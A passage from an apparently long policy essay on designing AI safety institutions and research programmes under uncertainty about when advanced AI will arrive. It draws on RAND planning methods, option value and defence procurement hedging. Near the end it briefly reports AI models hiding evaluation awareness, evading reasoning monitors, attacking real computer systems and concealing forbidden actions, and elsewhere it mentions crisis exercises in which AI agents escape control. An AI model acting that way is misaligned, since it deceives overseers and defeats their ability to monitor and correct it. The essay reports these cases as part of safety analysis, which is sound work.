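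Robust Decision Making runs the analysis backward, beginning with a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail. It has four steps, which the participants repeat until they settle on a plan:

1. Decision-makers set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They use statistics to find out which combinations of assumptions make the plan fail.
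4. Decision-makers compare ways of fixing those weaknesses, and either choose one or go back to the first step with a new plan.

Lempert and colleagues' main example is a water agency in southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure if costs, including those from shortages, were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

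The failures had a common cause. Costs rose sharply only when three things happened in the same future: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. RAND then tried a version in which the agency took the same first steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if the gap passed a set limit. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to spend some money early on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25.

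Most of the improvement therefore came from committing to check and adjust, without changing the agency's first actions. This is encouraging for designers of AI institutions, but a water agency has advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Droughts develop over years, and the agency will still exist at the next five-yearly check. It also controls the pipes and reservoirs it would need to change.

In another case, the method changed the answer. In 2007 the US Congress considered, and eventually renewed, a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of an attack with losses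 above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

The core in the invented example depends on a similar guess about future politicians, because its 65 points assume that a later government will certainly pay for it to grow. The analysis can run backward from there, by asking how likely expansion must be for the core to be the best choice:

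| Chance that a later government pays for expansion | Values of p at which the core has the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38–75% |
| 75% | 46–71% |
| 50% | 52–65% |
| 25% | None |

If the chance of expansion is below about 26%, the core isn't the best choice at any value of p. Two ministers who disagree about AI timelines could still agree that the plan needs a firmer promise of future money. They may also find it easier to get that promise than to settle their disagreement.

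*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions. But the method can't avoid probability entirely. Anyone who prefers a plan that fails in 25 futures to one that fails in 30 is implicitly giving some weight to each future. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures does not have a 60% chance of failing, because the count depends on which futures the analysts included, and more dry ones would have raised it.

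A bigger obstacle is that Robust Decision Making needs a model. RAND could build on existing software for simulating water systems, but nothing comparable predicts how a new regulator would affect AI companies' behaviour. People have proposed building such models for AI governance, but nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making analysis of an AI safety institution. Running a poor model thousands of times would mostly reveal its own weaknesses.

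### Assumption-Based Planning

An older RAND method needs neither a model nor probabilities. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, developed it while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. Army planners had been projecting current trends forward, which stopped making sense when the Soviet Union collapsed. The new method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

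1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that the plan rests on, and it is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Find out which of them are vulnerable. Planners choose how far ahead to look, then list plausible events within that time that would make each assumption false.
3. Define signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
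4. Define shaping actions, which are meant to stop an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. Planners imagine a world in which it has failed and work out what they could do now to be ready for it.

Planners can do the last three steps in any order, but all three depend on the first two. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action, because it helps if the car breaks down anyway.

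Imagine a national AI evaluation institute that opens in 2027, plans to have all its staff by 2031, and tests new models shortly before companies release them. Its founders might fill in the five steps like this:

| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not automate AI research before 2031 | Faster progress inside the companies | An outside evaluator finds that a company's research is moving at three times its historical rate | Advise the government on ways to slow development | Train twenty people first and give them a basic set of tests within a year |
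| Companies will let the institute test their models | A company refuses, or a government takes over its work | A leading model comes out without a test | Ask parliament for a legal right of access | Develop tests that work on models after release, and obtain security clearances for staff |
| Models become dangerous only after release | Companies use powerful models internally for months | A company uses a model for its own research for six months before release | Negotiate tests before internal use | Place staff inside the leading companies |
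| The next government will keep paying | An election or a budget crisis | The finance ministry refuses a multi-year budget | Do work that other ministries need | Arrange for a university to take over the tests and data |

The third assumption already looks doubtful. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that how a company uses AI internally can matter a great deal, regardless of what the company releases. An institute that tested models only shortly before release would be too late to affect that use.

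Writing assumptions down also helps with what Popper, using the economist Herbert Simon's term, calls uncertainty absorption. Junior staff usually know how weak the evidence is, but their doubts disappear as summaries pass up to their superiors. A forecast with an 80% interval spanning a century can easily reach a minister as a single year. If planners write down that the plan depends on AI arriving after 2031, the minister can at least ask how likely that is.

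Dewar, Builder and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and not the result of deliberate deception. But AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own progress and can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. An institute should therefore prefer signposts that outsiders can see, or get a right of access before it relies on ones they can't.

A signpost must also appear early enough for an institution to act on it. Even the AI Futures Project's models gave little warning of the speed-up that METR reported, and an institute that needs a year to hire people can't do much with such short notice. This is a reason to take hedging actions, such as training a small team, before any signpost appears.

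The evidence that the method works is thin and comes mostly from its inventors. Dewar lists users in the four main US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district, universities and private companies. He admits that surprises that never happened are difficult to count. One of his better examples is a 1987 military doctrine, which its writers revised after the analysis showed that it assumed an American lead in long-range weapons. In late 2000, the head of planning at a manufacturing company agreed that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market fell before the company had fully considered what to do about that assumption.

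In AI policy, the nearest thing to this method is the crisis exercise, which puts officials in a scenario where an assumption they rely on has failed. Girven, whose team at RAND runs such exercises, reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, including economic disruption, cyberattacks and AI agents that escape control. The aim is to find out what decisions and capabilities a government would need, without predicting which crisis will come. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons.

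Exercises like these are good for identifying hedging actions, because people notice what they lack when they have to act without it. They are less useful for comparing two institutional designs, because the organisers would have to run the same crisis with and without a particular body, and at an early and a late date. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for the full range of AI futures, including superintelligence within five years, but ten exercises on one pandemic scenario cover a small part of that range.

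### What waiting is worth

With p at 0.2, a government that learned AI's arrival date before choosing would pick the team for early arrival and the foundation for late arrival. Its expected value would be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84. Without knowing the date, the best it can do is 73, so the information is worth 11 points.

The information is worth more when the choice is closer. At p = 0.5, it is worth 20 points, because it raises the expected value from the core's 55 to 75. Without the core, it would be worth 27.5. Forecasts are therefore less valuable to a flexible institution, because it loses less when they are wrong.

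This suggests waiting until the date is clearer. Economists worked out the argument for waiting in the 1970s, when they studied whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry that year analyzed irreversible choices. People who build on a wilderness can't get it back if they later discover that it was worth more untouched, whereas people who wait can still build. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because it gives people a chance to learn more before they take an irreversible step.

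According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, this value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that for an all-or-nothing choice it can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. In the invented example, waiting could therefore add at most 11 points at p = 0.2, even if it had no drawbacks.

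Waiting usually does reduce what an institution can achieve. Suppose the government waits two years and then learns for certain when AI will arrive. If AI will arrive late, the foundation has lost two years and scores 85 instead of 90. If AI will arrive early, an emergency team that starts two years late gets a lower score, x. The expected value of waiting is 0.2x + 0.8 × 85, or 68 + 0.2x. Founding the slow foundation at once is worth 73, so waiting is better only if x is more than 25. If the late team could still achieve 40 of its original 60 points, waiting would be worth 76. If AI had already arrived and the team could do nothing, waiting would be worth 68, and acting at once would have been better.

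In the wilderness case, waiting keeps both choices open, but with AI it can close one of them, because AI may arrive before the institution is ready. Building an institution too soon can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which are expensive and hard to put to any other use. A regulator with hundreds of specialists in one kind of AI model, and a law that describes only that kind, could be just as hard to convert. Irreversibility is therefore an argument against rigid institutions as well as against delay.

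It is also doubtful that governments would learn much by waiting. In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that uncertainty about timelines will probably last until it is too late for anything but "knee-jerk" responses. A government that says it is waiting for more certainty has in effect chosen a knee-jerk response. Ord may be too pessimistic about partial learning, since forecasts changed a good deal in the second half of 2026. But they moved towards earlier dates, so a government that had waited for them would have learned that it had less time than it thought.

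The original argument also assumed that people learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that information in Arrow and Fisher's model arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But a government can't get much of the information it needs about AI just by waiting. METR could estimate the speed of Anthropic's research only because it already had people able to do the work and an agreement that gave them access. A government with no testing staff has to rely on what companies choose to publish. A small institution that starts now may therefore learn more than one that opens later, and the payoffs for the core don't include this advantage.

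For these reasons, starting small usually keeps more choices open than waiting does. Some policy writers have made this into a general strategy called "radical optionality". In a related proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to give decision-makers as many long-term options as possible, rather than aim to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

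Robustness and flexibility can conflict. A treaty against building superintelligence might prevent a disaster by stopping later leaders from changing their minds. A government that refused to sign so that it could keep its options open would be more flexible, but it could be less safe on both short and long timelines.

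## How defence procurement hedges against unknown needs

Armed forces spend heavily to prepare for wars that may never happen, without knowing when the next one will start or who will fight it. They can't wait to find out, because missiles and warships take years to build. Defence ministries hedge by paying rival teams to develop the same thing, setting up special units for unlikely disasters, and preserving the ability to restart production. All three practices are old enough that there is a record of what they cost and how they go wrong.

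### Rival designs

Parallel development means paying for several designs at once and dropping the weaker ones after testing. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson, who had worked on the problem at RAND, published a model of when this is worth the money. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design will also work eventually, but it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a good design if it has one, and a poor one if it doesn't.

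With n prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ. Therefore:

expected cost in millions of dollars = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

The table adds the chance of having a finished fighter within four years, which follows from the same assumptions:

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Finished within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90m | 58 months | 40% |
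| Two at once | $88m | 50.8 months | 64% |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | 78% |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | 87% |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | 40% |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the air force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. A third prototype raises the total cost by $2.8 million and saves about four months. Nelson assumed that each month saved was worth $1 million, which makes three the best number of prototypes.

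Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, trying one design and starting another only if the first is poor. The bottom row shows that this is cheaper but slower. It is better than building two prototypes at once only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000. It also does badly against a deadline, because a second attempt that succeeds isn't finished until the end of the fifth year. A government that tries one kind of AI safety body, and plans to try another only if the first disappoints, likewise saves money but risks delay.

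Parallel development doesn't suit every project. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), which presents an earlier version of the model, recommends it when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The wartime atomic bomb project met the first two conditions. Scherer recounts that in May 1942 the US government was backing five ways of producing the explosive material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. The centrifuge, one of the two favourites in December 1941, proved unworkable, and the government cancelled its plant within a year. Four other methods went into production. Scherer admits that there is no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel development, and famous successes like this one are a biased sample.

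### When rival teams fail together

Suppose three teams are working on ways to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models, and each is 30% likely to have one ready in time. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Real teams are rarely independent. An AI company might refuse access to all three, or they might all rely on the same mistaken theory. To see how much this matters, let s be the chance of a problem that defeats every team at once, and keep each team's overall chance at 30%. When that problem doesn't occur, each team must then succeed with probability 0.3/(1 − s), and the results are:

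| Chance of a shared failure | At least one of three teams succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 30% |

In the bottom row, three teams are no better than one. With a shared risk of 50%, a fourth team would raise the chance of success only from 47% to 49%, while cutting the shared risk to 20% would raise it to 60%. A funder in that position should look for a team that would fail for different reasons before paying for another similar one.

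Such teams can be hard to find. Scientific problems and the ways to attack them are often public knowledge, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out, so separate teams can easily choose the same approach. Scherer adds that a single organisation running several trials may favour one broad approach in all of them.

### Atlas and Titan

In 1954 Atlas was the most advanced American project to build an intercontinental ballistic missile. To save weight, its makers built the missile from rings of paper-thin steel and kept it rigid with gas pressure. According to the National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs*, sceptics feared that it would crumple when the engines first fired. In October 1955 the Air Force hired a second company to build Titan, a missile with a heavier, conventional airframe.

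Titan, the second missile, was expensive insurance, with its own contractors for the airframe, engines and guidance. A unit history, the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 6*, lists four launch complexes for it at Cape Canaveral and a plan for 69 test flights. In 1956 the Air Force Secretary, Donald Quarles, proposed cancelling either Atlas or Titan because he thought having both was redundant. Both survived his cost-cutting, and the government sped up its missile programmes after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957.

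Atlas didn't crumple, and it made its first successful flight in December 1957 after two failures. It entered service in September 1959. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) dates the first Titan squadron to April 1962, so if Atlas had failed, the United States would have waited more than two and a half extra years for its backup. A third missile, the solid-fuelled Minuteman, went on alert in October 1962, so Titan would have filled the gap alone for only about six months. The Air Force could not have known this in 1955, and would probably have hurried Titan along if Atlas had failed. But it had also given Titan refinements that it had left out of Atlas to avoid delay, and extra features make a backup less useful as insurance if they make it late.

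Titan also shared some of Atlas's weaknesses. Both burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which crews had to load just before launch, so even the improved versions of Atlas needed about fifteen minutes to fire. The first Titan and the last version of Atlas used the same warhead. Having a second missile therefore protected the country if Atlas's airframe proved too weak, but a faulty warhead could have affected both missiles.

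According to the Warren Museum's *Titan I*, the Air Force wanted Titan not only as a backup but also as a large missile with a longer range and a bigger payload than Atlas. The original Titan stayed on alert only from 1962 to 1965, but its successor, Titan II, served from 1963 to 1987. Titan II carried a much larger warhead, used fuel that could be stored in the missile, and could launch in under a minute. The second team's design was worth improving partly because the Air Force had asked for a more capable missile, not just a safer version of Atlas.

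### A special force for an unlikely war

A hedge force is a specialised unit for an unlikely but very serious contingency, working beside a general-purpose force that does everything else. In *Use “Hedge Forces” to Break the Pentagon’s Force-Structure Death Spiral* (March 2024), Patt and Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed one for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They argued that the US military had bought such sophisticated ships and aircraft that it could no longer afford to replace them all, but they thought existing forces were good enough for all but a few extreme cases. Their hedge force would use uncrewed vehicles as a moving minefield to slow the invasion fleet until long-range missiles could hit it. They estimated that buying and running it would cost about as much as two planned destroyers or one planned attack submarine.

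Clark's later article, *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, divides the work more precisely. The core fleet would handle everyday tasks and fairly large wars, and hedge forces would cover the hardest 5% of problems. Each hedge force would wait at an allied base near where it might have to fight, which takes fewer vessels than rotating forces from the United States.

Clark writes that Admiral Daryl Caudle argued for hedge forces in his first speech as head of the US Navy. Caudle made the idea official on February 9, 2026, when he published his Fighting Instructions, a guide to how the Navy organises and fights. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's announcement, *Chief of Naval Operations Unveils “Fighting Instructions” at U.S. Naval War College* (2026), calls the idea the "Hedge Strategy".

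The Navy then moved quickly, using parallel development. In June, *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026) reported that seven companies would compete to supply medium-sized uncrewed ships. At the end of September, the Navy chose three of them to build ten ships each. *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) puts the total at more than $1 billion, less than half of the $3 billion that Clark gives for a single destroyer. Three other companies got $15 million each and may still win later orders. The first ships are due before October 2027. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that a medium-sized uncrewed vessel went on deployment for the first time in October 2026.

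By late 2026 the Navy had ordered equipment for a hedge, but most of it didn't exist yet, and the Navy has "persistently struggled" to field larger uncrewed vessels (Trevithick 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*). The Hoover Institution's *Revisiting the Hedge Strategy with Renewed Urgency*, by Michael Brown and Lorin Selby, argues for a similar force of cheap uncrewed weapons and gives the risk of an invasion by 2027 as the reason to hurry. The new ships will barely have started to arrive by then. Brown and Selby note that the Pentagon begins preparing a budget three years before the money arrives. An AI emergency team that had to wait three years for funding would miss much of a five-year timeline before it hired anyone.

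### Objections to hedge forces

Clark admits that a force designed for one scenario will generally be of little use in others. If China never attacks, the ships' only benefit will have been deterrence, which is hard to prove. The Navy also has other uses for the money. At the 2026 CSIS event *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations*, the host described long deployments, postponed maintenance and strained supplies of critical munitions while introducing Caudle.

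The Navy's version is meant to be less narrow. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, describes a strategy that prepares for a range of conflicts instead of shaping the force around one. This makes the ships easier to justify, but it weakens the original argument. Patt and Clark's force was supposed to be cheap because it had only one job. If commanders can also send it anywhere they are short of ships, it may be elsewhere when the invasion comes.

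Much of the evidence comes from people who want hedge forces to succeed. Janes' *Wargames underscore value of hedge or tailored forces touted by CNO* reports that wargames in 2024–2026 showed what such forces could do, but the Hudson Institute ran the wargames and designed them to develop hedge forces. Brown discloses that he is a partner in a firm that invests in military technology companies. These interests don't make the idea wrong, but the Navy should want a test by someone with less to gain.

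Military bureaucracies may also be unable to hedge properly even when they want to. In *How the Military Can Keep its Edge*, FitzGerald and Cheney-Peters (2015) wanted the Pentagon to invest in many different weapons and in its ability to switch between them, even though this would leave it with less of each. But they judged a true hedging strategy "likely unachievable" at the time, because planning, purchasing and institutional culture all favoured long projects with well-defined goals. The 2026 order shows that the Navy can buy a hedge, but not yet that it can keep one through several budgets.

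An alternative to a special force is one design that can change jobs, which the Navy also tried with the Littoral Combat Ship. The programme began in the early 2000s, and the ships were meant to carry interchangeable equipment packages for hunting submarines, clearing mines or fighting other ships. Clark (2024) told Congress that after two decades and 35 ships, only the mine-clearing package was in service. The Navy cancelled the submarine-hunting package in 2022, partly because the available sonar was too heavy for the ship. It was retiring a third of the ships early, and Clark considered more than $6 billion largely wasted.

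The ship was flexible only in theory, because the Navy had bought the hull before the equipment worked. A legislature could repeat this mistake with an AI regulator by giving it broad powers to take on new tasks without funding staff who can do them.

### Skills that nobody is using

Standby capacity is the ability to resume doing something that nobody needs at the moment. This ability can disappear even if the closed factory and its drawings remain, so standby capacity may not be the cheapest hedge it appears to be, although they cost little to store.

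The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile made by Raytheon, is a recent example. In 2022 the United States sent more than 1,400 Stingers to Ukraine and needed to replace them. Greg Hayes, then chief executive of Raytheon's parent company, told investors that April that the Pentagon hadn't bought any for about 18 years. Small foreign orders had kept some production going, but some parts were no longer sold, and engineers would have to redesign electronics in the missile's nose. In May the Army ordered 1,300 missiles for about $625 million. A year later Wes Kremer, the head of Raytheon, told Defense One that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile. The company expected to deliver the order in 2026, about four years after it was placed.

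Fogbank is a more extreme case. It is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made the material until 1989. When the government later needed more to refurbish the W76 warhead, nobody could make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost an additional $69 million.

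Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original process depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern methods removed the impurity, and the new material didn't work properly. The original workers didn't know the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down. Continued production would have kept the impurity in the process without anyone needing to know that it mattered.

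Continued production can be expensive. The Army wanted to pause work on the Abrams tank at its only tank plant, in Ohio, because it already had enough tanks. Members of Congress argued that a pause would drive away skilled workers and suppliers, and they voted for more work. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that this had cost $436 million over two years.

Such spending is roughly worthwhile when the yearly cost of keeping a skill in use is less than the yearly chance of needing it urgently multiplied by the loss from having to rebuild it. The tank plant cost $218 million a year. At a 5% yearly chance of urgent need, that was justified only if a slow restart would have cost the country more than about $4.4 billion. A team of twenty people who test AI models might cost $6 million a year, which the same 5% chance would justify if the loss were more than $120 million. A serious AI accident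 could easily do more damage than that, although the calculation assumes that an experienced team would prevent it.

### What carries over to AI safety bodies

The most transferable lesson is that a skill has to stay in use. A government that wants emergency AI testers should have them test real models every month, rather than keep a list of experts to call in a crisis. The testers need useful ordinary work, perhaps for the regulator, with some of their time protected for emergencies. Their methods will also need to change faster than those of a missile factory. A worker who had built Stinger missiles decades earlier could still teach others how, because the product was known. An AI tester who left the field in 2021 would know very little about testing the systems of 2026, and old tests and training manuals would only help with examining models that are no longer used.

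Parallel development is also promising, because small trial institutions cost little compared with a full regulator. A government could give a public team, a university and a private auditor the same AI model with a hidden fault, then expand whichever found the fault most reliably. However, such a trial would reveal less about the eventual institution than a prototype reveals about the finished aircraft. It would show who can find a planted fault, but not who could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model against its commercial interests.

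The Pentagon also benefits from being the only buyer. It chose seven shipbuilders, tested their vessels and decided whose to order. Nobody in AI safety has that position. Governments, foundations and AI companies pay for separate bodies, and the companies can limit what outsiders see. This makes it harder to compare the bodies and close the weak ones, but it also means one minister's budget cut can't end all of them.

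Hedge forces are a less suitable model for AI institutions, at least for preparing for the early arrival of advanced AI. Clark's hedge forces are meant for the hardest 5% of problems, whereas Ord, Lifland and Kokotajlo all put the chance of early arrival at one in five or higher. If these estimates are even roughly right, adding a small unit to a regulator designed for slow change would be far too little. A small unit makes more sense for a narrower danger, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control, which the regulator's ordinary staff would lack both the skills and the legal powers to handle.

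Defence hedges also survive for reasons that AI safety bodies can't count on. Congress passes a defence budget every year, so a programme that loses one year can try again the next. Contractors also help keep programmes going because they profit from them. The Air Force cancelled the forerunner of Atlas in 1947, but its maker, Convair, continued the work with leftover funds and its own money until the Air Force resumed the project in 1951. The same incentive helped keep the tank plant open against the Army's wishes. *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (Ceder, 2026) reports that two companies sued in July 2026 after the Navy left them out of its uncrewed ship programme. An AI testing institute has few suppliers who would fight for it, and the companies it inspects may be glad to see it close.

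## Research programmes that pay off early and late

A safety research programme can fail even if its ideas are good. AI may transform the world before the results are ready, or engineers may change how they build AI so much that the results no longer apply. A funder therefore needs to ask how soon people could use the research, and whether it would survive a change in how AI is built. Some current kinds of work sort roughly as follows:

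| | Would probably survive a change in how AI is built | Would probably need redoing |
|---|---|---|
| Usable within about two years | Protecting models from theft; comparing AI work with human work | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; translating its internal activity into text |
| Usable later, if at all | The mathematics of ideal agents; training new researchers | A full explanation of how today's networks work |

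Comparisons with human work can remain useful even for completely new kinds of AI, because the judges don't need to know how the AI works. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, and count how often a client would accept the agent's work. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the index began and 15.8% in a later round, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But AI can become too capable for such tests to measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

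The upper-right cell includes a tool that translates the numbers inside a language model into English, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The tool is built from two copies of the model. One copy describes a set of internal numbers in words, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers match the originals. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and each pair is specific to the model it came from.

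Near-term work can produce results in under a year. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an automated method for finding weaknesses in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom the company rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as January 2027 and the company's confidence as moderate. Anthropic judged that it had reached the goal in October 2026.

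It is harder to predict when the work in the bottom row will pay off. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners and decision-makers, could apply to any AI that pursues goals, but nobody knows when engineers will be able to use it. A full explanation of today's networks might take just as long and apply to fewer systems. It may be a better bet than that suggests, because the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has lasted since 2017, and some methods for studying it may carry over to its successor.

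### The case for work that people can use now

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in early 2025 that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He imagined a company that expected to build AGI by then and would accept no more than three months' delay for safety. He assumed that safety researchers would make no major breakthroughs in that time.

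His priorities were to keep models' reasoning readable and monitor it, limit the harm that an untrustworthy model could do, learn how models deceive people, and improve testing and security. He wanted basic research to continue, but thought it was too risky to work out the fundamentals first. He aimed to get safely to the first AI that could do safety research itself, which would then do much of the remaining work.

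This is a good plan for a company that will not slow down. Hobbhahn deliberately assumed that nobody would stop racing, so he wrote less about what to do if governments intervene. If they slowed development, some of the research he ranked lower would have time to produce results.

### The case for foundational work

The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* defends slow research without relying on long timelines. If no quick project would help, a researcher should choose a longer one even when AI is close, because it at least has some chance of being ready in time.

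The post's author doesn't believe the premise, and a reader replied that nobody could be confident in it because people have done almost no work on near-term approaches. The premise also has to be almost exactly true. If a slow project has a 10% chance of working if finished, but there is a 65% chance that AI arrives first, its overall chance of helping is 3.5%. An equally valuable quick project with a 4% chance of working would be the better choice.

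A stronger reason to start foundational work early is that extra staff may not be able to speed it up later. A hundred people can test a hundred models at once, but they can't correct a theory until someone has found out what is wrong with it. Suppose a programme has S years of steps that must happen in sequence and P years of work that people can share. With n times the original staff, it takes

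time in years = S + P/n

For a programme that would take the original staff 12 years, this gives:

| Years of sequential steps | Original staff | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 10.2 |

If results are needed by the start of 2042, a funder who will eventually have ten times the staff can wait until late 2040 to start the top programme, but must start the bottom one in 2031.

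Nobody knows S in advance, and researchers who want money now have a reason to overestimate it. Sequential steps can also be quick. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read which concepts a model is using partway through its computation. A later version, the R-lens, improved on it, and by October Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) had built that improvement into a third version. Each later version depended on an earlier one, but all three appeared within ten months because researchers could test a new lens on existing models almost at once. A sequence takes much longer if each step requires a new generation of researchers or years of watching how AI behaves in use.

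### Two interpretability teams change course

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a long agenda for the field. Its contributors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose teams had both moved away from the field's most ambitious goal by the end of 2026.

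Google DeepMind's team was the first to give up ambitious reverse-engineering and work directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well, a change Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and measures progress on practical stand-in tasks, and it has urged other researchers to take the same approach.

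Anthropic's interpretability team then changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being enough. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the monitoring that Hobbhahn relied on will miss more, and someone will have to examine the model's internals instead.

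Interpretability researchers are also well placed to help Anthropic explain incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

The old goal of completely explaining internal activity had also proved difficult, and translating that activity into text was working better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

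Anthropic gave up full explanation as its main goal, though the team still does basic science on how models reason and how the effects of training spread to new situations. This meant giving up the best hope of strong assurance. Someone who understood every mechanism in a model could in principle check that none was dangerous, while a monitor can only catch what it has some way of recognising.

Some of the longer-term work continues in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers on temporary projects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) builds on an argument that individual neurons, among the basic units of a network, are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. Even this project is partly practical, because the neurons Shone and Dunlap chose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually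 less well than tools trained on labelled examples.

Universities and non-profits can continue the rest. The 2025 agenda had contributors from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern University and several independent research groups. They don't depend on one company's priorities, but they seldom have as much access to the newest models as Anthropic's staff do.

The move makes sense for Anthropic, because few others can investigate its models in such detail. It is less reassuring for the field, because two leading teams have made a similar change within about a year, and working in parallel offers little protection when teams choose the same approach. A foundation that wants to hedge against advanced AI arriving late now has a better reason to fund the longer agenda elsewhere.

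### Can future AI do the slow research?

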